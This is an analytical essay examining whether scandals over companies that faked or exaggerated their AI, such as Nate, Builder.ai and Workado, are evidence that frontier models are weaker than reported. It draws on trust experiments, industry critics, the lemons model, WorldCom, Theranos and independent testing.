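By this reasoning, news that a founder lied should harm other AI companies less than news that an algorithm failed. But a scandal at one company does sometimes hurt others. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research by Roehm and Tybout, in which a scandal about Burger King's hamburger meat lowered people's opinion of its competitor Wendy's. This happens when either the company or the subject of the scandal is typical of the category. A crypto scheme on WhatsApp probably doesn't strike many people as a typical AI company, but Builder.ai, with its famous backer and high valuation, may have seemed much more typical.

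Some exposures involve both a lie and a technical failure. The FTC accused Workado of falsely advertising that its tool could detect AI-written text with nearly 99 percent accuracy. The agency alleged that the tool's model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively and was no better than a coin flip. One reader may conclude that Workado was dishonest, and another that AI cannot detect AI-written text. The studies of algorithmic mistakes are more relevant to the second reader. They are less relevant to Nate than to Workado, because human workers largely did the work Nate attributed to its software, and they are hardly relevant to trading bots that never existed.

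*AI-washing*, the experiment with 401 Americans, directly tested a false claim about AI. Participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictitious company, PWXL, that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. In the scenario, they fell ill a few months later and the insurer paid less than they expected. They then learned whether it had used AI to calculate their coverage. Their average attitudes toward the company, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), were as follows.

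| | Company used AI | Company did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to use AI | 2.49 | 2.44 |
| Claimed not to use AI | 2.12 | 3.39 |

In their experiment, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared companies that lied about whether they used AI with honest companies that made the same claims. A company that falsely claimed to use AI did about as well as one whose claim was true, but a company that falsely denied using AI did much worse than one whose denial was true, with an effect size of 0.97. Participants' willingness to renew their policies followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people now expect exaggerated claims about AI because they have seen so many. If so, exposing another exaggeration would change few minds, which counts against the officials' argument.

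However, the result depends on which companies are compared. Among companies that did not use AI, the one that falsely claimed to use it scored 2.44 and the honest one scored 3.39, so by this measure the false claim lowered the score by almost a full point. By the same method, falsely denying AI use lowered the score by less than 0.4 points. Participants also seem to have disliked an insurer that let AI decide their coverage, since the honest company that used AI scored 0.9 points below the honest company that did not. A company that falsely claimed to use AI may therefore have lost points for lying and gained about as many for not using AI. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so it is weak evidence that people don't mind false claims of AI use.

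The insurer also disappointed its customer in every version of the story, so participants' opinion of it was already poor and a lie could not lower it much. The researchers measured opinions of the company that lied, but not whether the lie changed opinions of other companies or of AI. They asked about AI in general only to adjust for participants' existing attitudes.

These experiments don't directly test the officials' argument. Longoni and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux studied mistakes made by AI, and Manoli and colleagues studied misconduct by AI. *AI-washing* studied a lie about AI, but only its effect on the liar. None of the four measured whether people who learn that a company faked its AI then think less of frontier models. The results make such an effect plausible, especially when people interpret the news as a failure of AI rather than a lie by a company, but they give no estimate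 of its size.

### Distrust, doubt and disbelief

Low trust in AI in a poll can reflect several different opinions. Some respondents may distrust the companies that make AI or doubt that its answers are accurate. Others may think AI is overhyped, even if they don't fault the models themselves. Only some will believe that the technology is weak, so low trust doesn't necessarily mean that the public has seen through the hype.

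In one of the experiments, Longoni and colleagues told 200 people about a failure in a county police department's work to prevent child abuse, and blamed either an algorithm or a person. They then asked about a Rhode Island police department that used an algorithm or a person for the same kind of work. Participants expected more errors from the algorithm (5.42 versus 4.45) and had less trust in a department that used one (2.52 versus 4.02). The expected errors statistically accounted for only about 0.36 points of the 1.5-point gap in trust. The rest must have had another source, and participants may not have wanted a machine involved in such decisions, however accurate it was. A poll that asked only about trust would not have separated doubts about accuracy from other reasons for distrusting AI.

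People can distrust AI companies and still believe that AI is very powerful. Someone may tell a pollster both that AI companies are untrustworthy and that AI is developing too fast. The second answer suggests that they take the technology seriously, since there is less reason to worry about the speed of something that doesn't work. It would be a mistake to count this person as a skeptic about frontier capabilities.

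Ordinary polls do not show that scandals cause distrust. If trust falls after a well-known exposure, the cause might be the exposure, but it might also be worries about jobs, a bad experience with a chatbot, or news of a real AI system causing harm. Asking respondents whether they had heard of Builder.ai would help only a little, because people who follow such news probably already differ from others in their views of AI.

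A more convincing test would randomly assign people to read about a company that faked its AI, a company that lied about something unrelated, or neither. Researchers could then ask everyone to predict how well a named frontier model had done on a set of problems, and pay them for accuracy, as Dreyfuss and Raux did. If readers of the AI story made lower predictions than the other two groups, news of the fraud would have changed their beliefs about capability. If they made the same predictions as the others but refused to use the model, it would have changed only their trust.

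## What critics of the industry conclude from the scandals

Professional critics of the AI industry know much more about it than the participants in these experiments did, and they have published what they think a fake or exaggerated product shows. They mostly discuss real products from well-known companies that did less than advertised, rather than outright frauds like Cryptoaiml.

### "AI" as a marketing term

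Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term that doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. They identify at least five kinds of automation sold under the name: making decisions about people, classifying images or users, recommending things, converting speech or text from one form to another, and generating text and images. Companies that sold speech synthesis or machine translation generally didn't call it AI until the 2010s, when deep learning became practical and investors grew interested. Bender and Hanna would not be surprised if some of today's AI products were just "a fancy wrapper around some spreadsheets."

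This view broadens what counts as AI washing. On the usual definition, a company that really has AI can honestly say so. But if the word only serves to make software seem humanlike, any company that sells "AI" is overselling, and Nate was an extreme case of a common practice. Bender and Hanna do call artificial intelligence a "con", and they don't limit the charge to start-ups.

Two of Bender and Hanna's examples involve large companies. In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, and promoted it as able to summarize papers and solve math problems. Scientists found that it made things up, including citations, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. That same month, Elon Musk announced that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" mode was available, and hours later a car using it was involved in an eight-car pileup near San Francisco. Bender and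 Hanna write that in these and similar cases someone oversold an automated system, people relied on the claims, and they or others got hurt.

They therefore use the examples mainly as evidence that overselling is dangerous. Galactica is better evidence about frontier developers than Nate, because Meta builds large language models itself and made the claims in its own name. But Galactica was a 2022 model, and its invented citations showed that it was unreliable, not that it had no capabilities.

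Bender and Hanna accept that some of these technologies work. They approve of modern spell-checkers and of software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most scrutiny, and they say machine translation can work well for newspapers in major languages. They also describe current language models as far more versatile than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements into questions. Still, they want people to distrust the label "AI" and discount what developers say, and they believe the systems fall far short of what companies promise. Their examples support that belief for grand promises, such as replacing doctors, but don't measure what the best models can do.

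### Zitron's financial case

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, bases his argument mainly on the industry's finances. In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (2026), he claims that OpenAI and Anthropic bring in at least 89 percent of all AI revenue and that both lose billions of dollars a year. He thinks their sales depend on subscriptions priced below cost and on employers that have let staff use AI without limit but are already starting to cap their spending. He says only the companies that sell equipment for data centres make a profit.

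All of this could be true even if the models were excellent, since a company can lose money on a good product by charging too little for it. Zitron needs other arguments to show that the models are weak, and he offers several. He argues, for example, that language models only produce a likely output, so they will always make mistakes without detecting them, and nobody can safely rely on them. This objection to their reliability is strong where a single error does serious damage, but much weaker where a person or a program can easily check the answer.

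Zitron also writes that if AI could do what its promoters claim, one-person software companies would be making billions and nobody could still earn a living as an accountant or lawyer. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that models can already replace whole professions. But a model could do half of an accountant's tasks very well without replacing the accountant, so the fact that accountants still have jobs doesn't show that models are weak. His remaining argument, which outside testers can check, is that models seem to improve only on benchmarks (standardized tests) that developers specifically train them to beat.

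Zitron's examples of exaggerated products are close to AI washing. *I Will Never Respect A Website* discusses Dave McCann, an IBM executive who uses what he calls a collection of AI agents, the industry's term for software that carries out a task of several steps on its own. McCann's agents scan his calendar for client meetings and draft ten things he should know before each one. Zitron says this is simply a language model summarizing documents, and he calls the word "agent" an intentional deception. He makes the same complaint about OpenClaw, a program whose website advertises "real magic" and lists uses such as removing spam and scheduling reminders. These examples are good evidence of inflated language, but they are poor evidence that the software fails, because Zitron doesn't deny that McCann gets his briefing.

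Zitron also thinks that AI products hide human labour, though differently from Nate. Alex Heath, a technology reporter, dictates his ideas to Anthropic's Claude, which writes a first draft. He then spends up to half an hour revising it with the model. Heath says he now spends 30 to 40 percent less time writing. Zitron doubts this and argues that language models persuade people to do most of the work and then give AI the credit. Neither reports a measurement. Unlike Nate's investors, Heath knows who is doing the work, so if he has misjudged the benefit, it is not because someone faked the automation.

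Some of Zitron's opponents describe him as more extreme than this. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who writes that he is skeptical not only of AI's uses, revenue and future but also "that AI is a thing at all". Zitron's own writing in 2026 is more moderate. He says that large language models "are real and do some things", but none of the things that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has in mind when he warns that AI will eliminate white-collar jobs. When Zitron writes elsewhere that they are "not 'artificial intelligence' at all", he means that they don't think or know anything, which is a separate question from what they can do. He clearly believes that frontier models are much weaker than reported, but he doesn't say that they have no capability.

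Piper, in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, also describes Zitron's theory that OpenAI misstates its revenue. He compared the company to FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022, and said he would bet that OpenAI counts free usage as sales, though he admitted he had no proof. Even if Zitron were right, the deception would resemble the one alleged at Builder.ai, where the sales figures were in doubt and the product partly worked.

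His record on company finances is also a reason for caution. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu points out in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, and operating profit rose from $47 billion to $83 billion. He was badly wrong about money, his main subject, but he could still be right or wrong about the models.

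### Marcus on reliability and forecasts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist retired from New York University, has criticized neural networks since the 1990s and once sold his own machine-learning start-up to Uber. In December 2024, he wrote in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that AI is of course real and that he uses speech recognition and satellite navigation almost every day. He called large language models "wildly overrated" but already dangerous, because people can use even an unreliable model to produce propaganda. He also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as a person across most mental work, to arrive eventually, but thinks developers will need new ideas to build it.

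Marcus and the optimists mainly disagree about what a correct answer shows. In 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published examples of reasoning problems that OpenAI's GPT-3 got wrong. Casey Newton, in his Platformer essay on AI skeptics, points out that GPT-4 later answered Marcus's prompts correctly. Marcus replies that developers had probably trained the newer models on those very examples, and that the models still fail when someone changes the problem slightly. Testing models on problems of the same type that they can't have seen would settle the matter, because if Marcus is right they should do much worse than on the published ones, whereas models that have learned the general skill should do about as well on both.

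Marcus uses exaggerated products mainly as evidence against forecasts. His *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* cites Cruise, which put $9 billion into driverless cars and shut down its robotaxi business in December 2024. It also cites OpenAI's video generator, Sora. The day after OpenAI unveiled Sora, Marcus predicted that it would have trouble with object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when out of view, and he found the same problem in the version released that December. He complains that optimists never predict specific failures or apologize for mistaken promises. He himself admits that computers mastered Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he had expected.

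These cases are a reason to discount developers' predictions. They are less useful for judging current models, since a robotaxi company may close because its cars drive badly or because it costs too much to run. Marcus also argued that progress was slowing, citing a rise from 34.3 to 35.1 between two versions of Google's Gemini on a test called LiveBench. One small gain on one test is weak evidence of a general slowdown, and he made the argument before any 2025 or 2026 model was released.

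Marcus therefore rejects the claim that frontier models have no real capability. He partly agrees with the claim that they are much weaker than reported, because he thinks high scores exaggerate how well they handle unfamiliar problems. He didn't say the scores were false.

### Products that work and products that cannot

*AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, warns about AI that doesn't work as claimed, especially software that predicts people's futures, such as who is likely to become a criminal. Benjamin Riley, an education writer who considers himself an AI skeptic, describes Narayanan and Kapoor as moderates who like AI and can be quite optimistic about particular uses.

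Prediction might deserve separate treatment because whether a person commits a crime next year may depend on events that haven't happened yet, in which case no amount of computing power would make the forecast reliable. A model that summarizes a contract is given all the information it needs. The failure of one crime predictor is therefore a reason not to buy others, but it is hardly evidence that a language model can't summarize a contract.

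Narayanan has also warned about products that work but look better than they are. In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI were offering tools that search the internet and write long reports. The journalist Max Read quotes Narayanan as saying that the report format impresses people just as the first chatbots' fluent conversation did, and that people underestimate how hard it is to check the facts in a ten-page paper. The format can make a tool seem better than it is even if the company advertises it accurately. Readers can think the tool is very capable and still check its reports before trusting them.

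In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, both real technologies. Their view supports being wary of products labelled AI and asking for proof of developers' claims, but it doesn't imply that frontier models in general are much weaker than reported.

### Newton's two camps

Marcus stated his views in response to a December 2024 essay that Newton wrote after attending a conference in Berkeley with AI developers and safety researchers. Newton concluded that critics who work on AI or study it believe it is "real and dangerous", while critics who write about it from outside believe it "is fake and sucks". He put himself in the first group and accused the second of fixating on what AI can't do, such as counting the letters in "strawberry", while ignoring what it can.

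He then set out the outsiders' argument as he understood it. Language models only predict text, so they can't become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. Making them larger has started to bring smaller gains. These limits are permanent, and the products will never be good enough for most people to pay for, so investors will probably never get their money back.

Someone could accept every step of this argument without believing that AI is fake. The steps concern superintelligence, future progress and profits, and a model could be very useful today and still disappoint on all three. The confusion partly comes from Newton's definition of "real" AI as a genuine innovation that will probably sustain a large and profitable industry. By that definition, a brilliant model that never made money would not be real. Two of his arguments, that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and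 that technology companies planned to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure the next year, are also better evidence of demand than of capability. His list of recent uses is more relevant, and includes restoring the lost voice of a patient with ALS.

Marcus objected that Newton had presented a false choice, since a stupid AI can be dangerous too. He also denied holding the view Newton associated with him, and Newton had acknowledged in his essay that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". The technology writer Edward Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, called the division useless at best, because it ignores how AI companies make money and what harm their products already do. He accused Newton of treating any technology that needs a lot of computing power as "AI" in order to defend generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.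 Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* similarly argues that AI can be real or fake depending on the implementation.

Dave Karpf drew his lesson from ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that is supposed to help police locate gunfire. A 2012 New York Times article asked whether the system threatened privacy, a question that makes most sense if it works. In 2024, the newspaper reported on an audit that found the system wasted New York police officers' time. Karpf concluded that journalists and regulators should ask whether a product works before governments buy it. He wrote that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but he worries that its makers promise far more.

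Karpf agreed with Newton that skeptics can be slow to admit progress. Some say AI can handle text but not images, then images but not video, without acknowledging how fast it is improving. But Karpf thinks wrong predictions by powerful people deserve less forgiveness, because those people gain from them. If Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raises money by saying his product will "solve all of physics" and it never does, he won't have to give the money back. That incentive is a good reason to discount such promises, though it doesn't show how capable the current product is.

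### Whom the division describes

Riley tested Newton's division by sorting skeptics into eight groups and asking whether the members of each group think AI is fake or think it sucks. He treated Marcus as a ninth case because Marcus belongs to several groups.

The groups have different concerns. Some cognitive scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and some linguists study the models' limits while using them in their own research. Other skeptics worry about art or education. Riley concluded that seven of the eight groups do not believe AI is fake. Skeptics in education, for example, fear that students will let AI do their thinking for them, which they would have no reason to fear if AI were fake. He put Bender among the scholars associated with DAIR and wrote that they "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake". Narayanan and Kapoor belong to a group that doubts AI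 will kill everyone.

Riley answered "kind of" only for the group he called neo-Luddites, which includes Zitron and the writers of the blog Pivot to AI. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton gave only these names. Riley belongs to the movement whose opinions he is summarizing, so he may make his allies sound more reasonable than they are. But Simon Willison, whom Riley put among the technical skeptics, said the description sounded right.

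The division describes a mood on social media, though it misdescribes the published critics. Read, a self-described AI skeptic, thinks Newton was mostly responding to this mood, and says he also finds the smug dismissal of AI on Bluesky annoying. Karpf admits that he has surely posted some version of "AI is fake and it sucks", probably while laughing at a headline.

Even people who call AI fake may not mean it literally. One self-described Luddite commented under Read's article that "fake" referred to the AI industry, whose finances depend on the belief that language models will lead to AGI. The commenter thought it self-evident that "there is real technology there" and had used it to choose an outfit, but might well have answered yes if a pollster had asked whether AI was fake.

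None of the six critics discussed here (Bender, Hanna, Zitron, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor) goes so far as to conclude that frontier AI has no real capability. Zitron comes closest, and even he says that language models do some things.

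## Whether fraud at some companies is evidence about others

The second premise of the scandal inference is that frontier developers are relevantly like the companies that faked their AI. Its plausibility depends heavily on which companies one compares them with. Bender, Zitron and Marcus don't need this premise, because they criticize the large developers directly and so don't have to show that OpenAI resembles Nate.

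### Choosing a comparison group

A common way to judge an unfamiliar case is to check how often the outcome occurred in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. This can work better than picturing the case in detail. *Inside outside view* describes an experiment in which students who imagined how, where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a control group expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another experiment, people finished a task an average of one day before its deadline, which was also when they said they had finished similar tasks in the past.

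Fraud at some companies is hard to use as evidence about another because every company belongs to many groups, and their fraud rates may differ. OpenAI belongs to the group of companies that say they have AI, along with Cryptoaiml and the makers of AI pillows, but also to the smaller group whose models outsiders can test. Nobody has measured the fraud rate in either group. Suppose that 1,000 companies advertise AI and 200 of them are lying. Of the 1,000, 20 sell access to a model that anyone can test, and one of those 20 is lying. The fraud rate is then 20 percent in the larger group and 5 percent in the smaller one, and a developer like OpenAI belongs to both.

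Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek notes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that they usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens. He argues that rival accounts have their own versions of the problem, including the one that defines probability as a person's degree of belief. So a skeptic can't avoid it by saying that 20 percent is only a personal estimate, because the estimate still depends on starting from all companies that advertise AI.

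*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer that covered thousands of AI start-ups could compare its predictions with later losses and adjust how it groups the companies. Someone judging a handful of frontier developers has too few outcomes to do this.

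People can also choose whichever comparison group gives the answer they want. *Inside outside view* recounts a dispute in which Robin Hanson, an economist, argued that forecasts should start from a reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that this leads to "reference class tennis". A defender of OpenAI might compare it with other companies whose products outsiders can test. A critic might respond by comparing it with heavily funded companies that promised to transform an industry, such as Theranos.

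Saniger could allegedly exaggerate Nate's automation rate because he controlled who saw the real one. The word "AI" may have made his story more attractive, but secrecy kept it from being exposed. This suggests grouping claims by whether outsiders can check them, rather than grouping companies by what they sell. A developer's claim about an unreleased model may then belong with Nate's, even if its claim about a model already on sale doesn't.

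### When discounting everyone is rational

The experiments by Longoni and colleagues suggest that people lump algorithms together partly because they see them as alike. But distrusting a whole category can also be a sensible response to ignorance, as *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed with second-hand cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"). Buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, and buyers offer even less.

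In Akerlof's worked example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, measured in money, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. If both could see each car's quality, every car would be sold. Suppose instead that only owners know the quality, and that the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars then stop selling. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is always less than *p*, so no cars are sold.

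Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers lose and the honest business it drives away. Podolsky made much the same claim when he charged Nate's founder. The lemons model explains how dishonesty can drive away honest business even if investors make no mistakes.

Still, the buyers in this model are right only about the average quality of the cars. They have no information about any particular car, so their refusal to pay full price for an unexamined one doesn't show that it is a lemon. The model therefore gives good reason to discount developers' unaudited claims, but not to conclude that frontier models are much weaker than their developers report.

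Akerlof also describes what ends the discount. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk. A brand name lets customers retaliate by no longer buying, and licences and diplomas certify that a person has reached a certain standard. A certificate helps only if the certifier is credible. Akerlof's example is the able student from an unreliable school, whom employers pass over because they can't trust the school's judgment. Elsayed lists audits as a remedy for AI washing, corresponding to certification for greenwashing, but an audit also helps only if the auditor is credible.

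Customers of frontier developers have some of these protections. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot can try it on their own work and cancel if they're disappointed, while Nate's investors paid before they learned how the app worked. But trying a product reveals only some of its qualities. A test drive, for example, doesn't show how long a car's gearbox will last.

### How much a test should change one's mind

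An example with invented numbers shows how honesty and testing combine. Suppose that 30 out of 100 companies have a capability, such as software that can reliably complete online purchases. Honest companies claim the capability only when they have it, while dishonest companies always claim it. The two groups are equally likely to have it.

If 90 of 100 companies are honest and 30% of each group has the capability, 27 honest companies claim to have it. All 10 dishonest companies also claim it, 3 of them truthfully. The probability that a bare claim is true is therefore 30/37, or 0.81. If only 50 companies are honest, 15 of them make the claim, as do all 50 dishonest companies, 15 of them truthfully. The probability falls to 30/65, or 0.46.

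Now suppose an independent tester examines every company that makes the claim. Companies with the capability pass 90 percent of the time, and companies without it pass 10 percent of the time through luck or flaws in the test. A pass is therefore nine times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, a figure called the likelihood ratio. If 90 companies are honest, an average of 27 of the 30 true claimants and 0.7 of the 7 false ones pass, so a claim backed by a pass is true with probability 0.97. If only 50 are honest, an average of 27 true claimants and 3.5 false ones pass, and the probability is 0.89.

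| Honest companies | Probability that a bare claim is true | Probability after a passed test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.79 |

If scandals lower someone's estimate of companies' honesty from 90 to 50 percent, their confidence in an untested claim should fall by 35 percentage points, but their confidence in a claim that has passed an independent test should fall by only 9. Even if every company were dishonest and its claims carried no information, a passed test would raise the probability that a claim is true from 30 to 79 percent. Scandals should therefore matter greatly when a company's word is the only evidence, and much less when there is a good independent test.

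This result depends on the test being good. If half of the companies without the capability could pass, perhaps because someone had leaked the questions, the likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 1.8. The probabilities after a pass would then be 0.89 and 0.61, and the industry's honesty would matter nearly as much as it did with no test. A test that the company runs itself may be even worse, because a dishonest company can report a pass whatever the result.

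The share of honest companies is also hard to estimate from the scandals, because regulators and journalists don't pick companies at random. They follow complaints and suspicions until they find a fraud, which they can do whether an industry has 10 dishonest companies or 50. A few exposures are therefore weak evidence about how many dishonest companies an industry has. Finding that a randomly chosen company was dishonest would be stronger evidence, since that is five times as likely in an industry with 50 dishonest companies as in one of the same size with 10.

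### Whether frauds need something real to copy

The scandals could also be evidence against skepticism. If many companies pretend to have AI, perhaps they do so because real AI exists and is valuable.

Some episodes fit this argument. Railways worked, even though at least one forecast of demand for them was absurd. In *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko quotes an account of the "traffic takers" who estimated demand for proposed British railways in the 1830s and 1840s. One of them visited a Wiltshire town on its fair day and counted the sheep. He assumed as many would come every day of the year, doubled or trebled the number to allow for "development", and calculated that sheep alone would let the line pay 15 percent.

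In other cases the promised product or business did not exist. In a famous story from the South Sea Bubble of 1720, a promoter sold shares in a venture without telling anyone what it was. Odlyzko (2020), in *An undertaking of great advantage, but nobody to know what it is*, calls the story apocryphal but only slightly more extreme than some documented cases. People have also sold shares in perpetual-motion machines, which can't exist.

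A fraud only needs people to believe that something is valuable, and they may be wrong. Fake AI would attract money whether frontier models were very capable or only had that reputation, so its existence is almost no evidence either way about their capability (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Nate and PGI Global were also attracting money before ChatGPT existed, so they can't have been copying the models of 2026.

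### WorldCom and the growth of the Internet

WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. Its subsidiary UUNET had the world's largest Internet backbone, a long-distance network that carries traffic between cities. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) says that people often thought UUNET carried more than 30 percent of all backbone traffic, so it should have known how fast the Internet was growing. In September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said that Internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years.

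Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman estimated how much traffic American backbones carried. In 1994 the main backbone was publicly funded and had precise records, which showed about 16 terabytes of traffic that December. Later estimates are rougher because most Internet providers kept their figures private. Coffman and Odlyzko put traffic at 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000. Odlyzko later estimated 80,000 to 140,000 for December 2002. Traffic therefore roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2002, whereas doubling every three months would have multiplied it by 16 each year.

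Simple arithmetic could have shown that the claim was false. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that, at that rate, traffic would have reached about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. That would have been about 5 million bits per second, around the clock, for each of 150 million American users. Odlyzko writes in *Internet growth* that most users then had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second.

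The Internet boom was real despite WorldCom's fraud. Odlyzko described a yearly doubling of Internet traffic as unprecedented; traditional voice networks were growing by about 10 percent a year. The growth rate that later became an exaggeration had been accurate in 1995 and 1996.

UUNET's growth figures may also have involved more confusion than deceit. In an email reproduced by Mauch (2010), Odlyzko notes that essentially all of the company's claims between 1998 and 2000 seemed to be about network capacity, not traffic (Boyne's remark about "usage" looks like an exception). A US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 nevertheless cited UUNET for an estimate that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days. By the end of 2000, UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

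Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the capacity of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about 500-fold, while demand for all uses, including telephone calls, grew about fourfold. An investor could have been right that Internet traffic was growing extraordinarily fast and still have lost everything. Similarly, heavy losses among AI investors would be poor evidence that the models don't work.

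People at other companies helped the false figure persist. Odlyzko, in *off-topic*, a summary of what network engineers told him in 2010, reports that experienced engineers at large companies had known by the late 1990s that the figure was wrong. Some said nothing out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found it useful when they wanted money for equipment. AT&T's Internet unit told customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year, until Odlyzko met its managers at the end of 2000 and persuaded them that it was only doubling. Many at the meeting seemed disappointed, although the news was good for AT&T. The company's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was rising.

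This part of the story should worry people who trust frontier developers. Several companies can repeat the same growth figure without any of them having checked it, and the silence of knowledgeable insiders doesn't confirm it. People who took measurements and published their data exposed the error.

### Theranos and the missing tests

Theranos shows that fraud at the leading company in a growing field can go further than WorldCom's exaggeration of something real. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. Investors valued it at about $9 billion, and it was the most prominent company making this claim, not a minor imitator of a more serious firm. In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos used its own device for only a small fraction of the tests it sold and relied on conventional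 machines for most of the others. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in January 2022.

Theranos secretly relied on ordinary blood testing, which worked, much as Nate allegedly relied on contract workers. But the advance that had attracted investors was not real. It is therefore little reassurance that a technology similar to the one a company claims already works, and the fact that language models plainly do something doesn't establish that the newest one does what its developer reports.

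Theranos made its claims hard to check. It treated its device as a trade secret and published very little that would have let scientists compare it with standard machines. Patients couldn't tell which machine had produced their results. The US Food and Drug Administration provided a real independent check when it cleared the company's test for a herpes virus in July 2015, but this was only one of the many tests that Theranos sold.

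A buyer who followed Akerlof's reasoning would have discounted Theranos's claims years before the fraud was exposed, because the company withheld the evidence that could have supported them. Once a developer releases a model, however, outsiders can test it on problems the developer has never seen and check the answers themselves. They can't see what happens on the developer's computers, so in principle people could secretly be doing the work, as they allegedly did at Nate. But those people would have to answer enormous numbers of users within seconds, at any hour and in many languages, which is even less plausible than the story about Builder.ai's 700 engineers. The trick is impossible with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on machines the developer doesn't control.

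### Shared incentives and investors

Defenders of the second premise can accept these differences and still argue that start-ups and frontier developers both need investment, sometimes from the same backers. Microsoft, for instance, put money into both Builder.ai and OpenAI. If investors reward bold claims and seldom check them, the pressures that led to exaggeration at small companies also exist at the largest ones, with far more money at stake. This argument does not require anyone at a frontier developer to be a criminal. AT&T's staff repeated a false figure because they believed it, and some engineers elsewhere did not correct it because it was useful.

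Fraud at some companies does justify doubt about how well investors check the claims of others. Nate's backers invested after asking how often people had to step in, and Theranos raised large sums without proving that its device worked. Backing from a famous investor is therefore weak evidence that a product works as claimed, and this applies to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as much as to its stake in Builder.ai.

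The argument from incentives is less convincing about capability, because an incentive to exaggerate is only a motive. Companies that make cars, batteries or medicines would also profit from exaggeration, and how much they get away with depends on how easily others can catch them. A frontier developer that sells to the same customers every month has more to lose from exposure than a crypto scheme whose operators plan to vanish. It also has rivals who would benefit from showing that its model can't do what the developer claimed.

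Competitors can't be relied on to expose inflated claims, though. Genuity, an Internet provider that competed with UUNET, knew that traffic wasn't doubling every three months. Odlyzko reports that its leaders decided not to say so publicly because people might suspect that Genuity was just losing market share. Rivals may keep quiet about an inflated figure if correcting it would make them look weak, or if the same figure helps them raise money.

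Outside testing is therefore the main difference between frontier developers and the exposed companies, but it covers only some of the developers' claims. If a developer reports how much faster its own staff work with its model, or what an unreleased model did in an internal trial, readers have little evidence beyond the developer's word, so other companies' exaggerations about their AI are a fair reason for doubt. If it reports that a model already on sale can solve a certain kind of problem, outsiders can test the model on new problems of that kind. After a good test, the record of Nate or Cryptoaiml should change their estimate of the model's ability very little.

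## What independent tests of frontier models show

Outsiders regularly test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so people who distrust these companies have other evidence to go on. This contradicts the third premise of the scandal inference, that belief in frontier capabilities rests on the developers' word. One type of test directly addresses the fraud alleged at Nate, where people were said to have secretly done the software's work.

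### Models that run on the user's own machine

A skeptic with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), run the model on a machine disconnected from the internet, and see whether it solves a new problem. This test rules out hidden staff doing the model's work more firmly than an audit of the company's offices probably could, and it doesn't require trusting the company.

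The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so this check covers the frontier only after a delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that since January the leading open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

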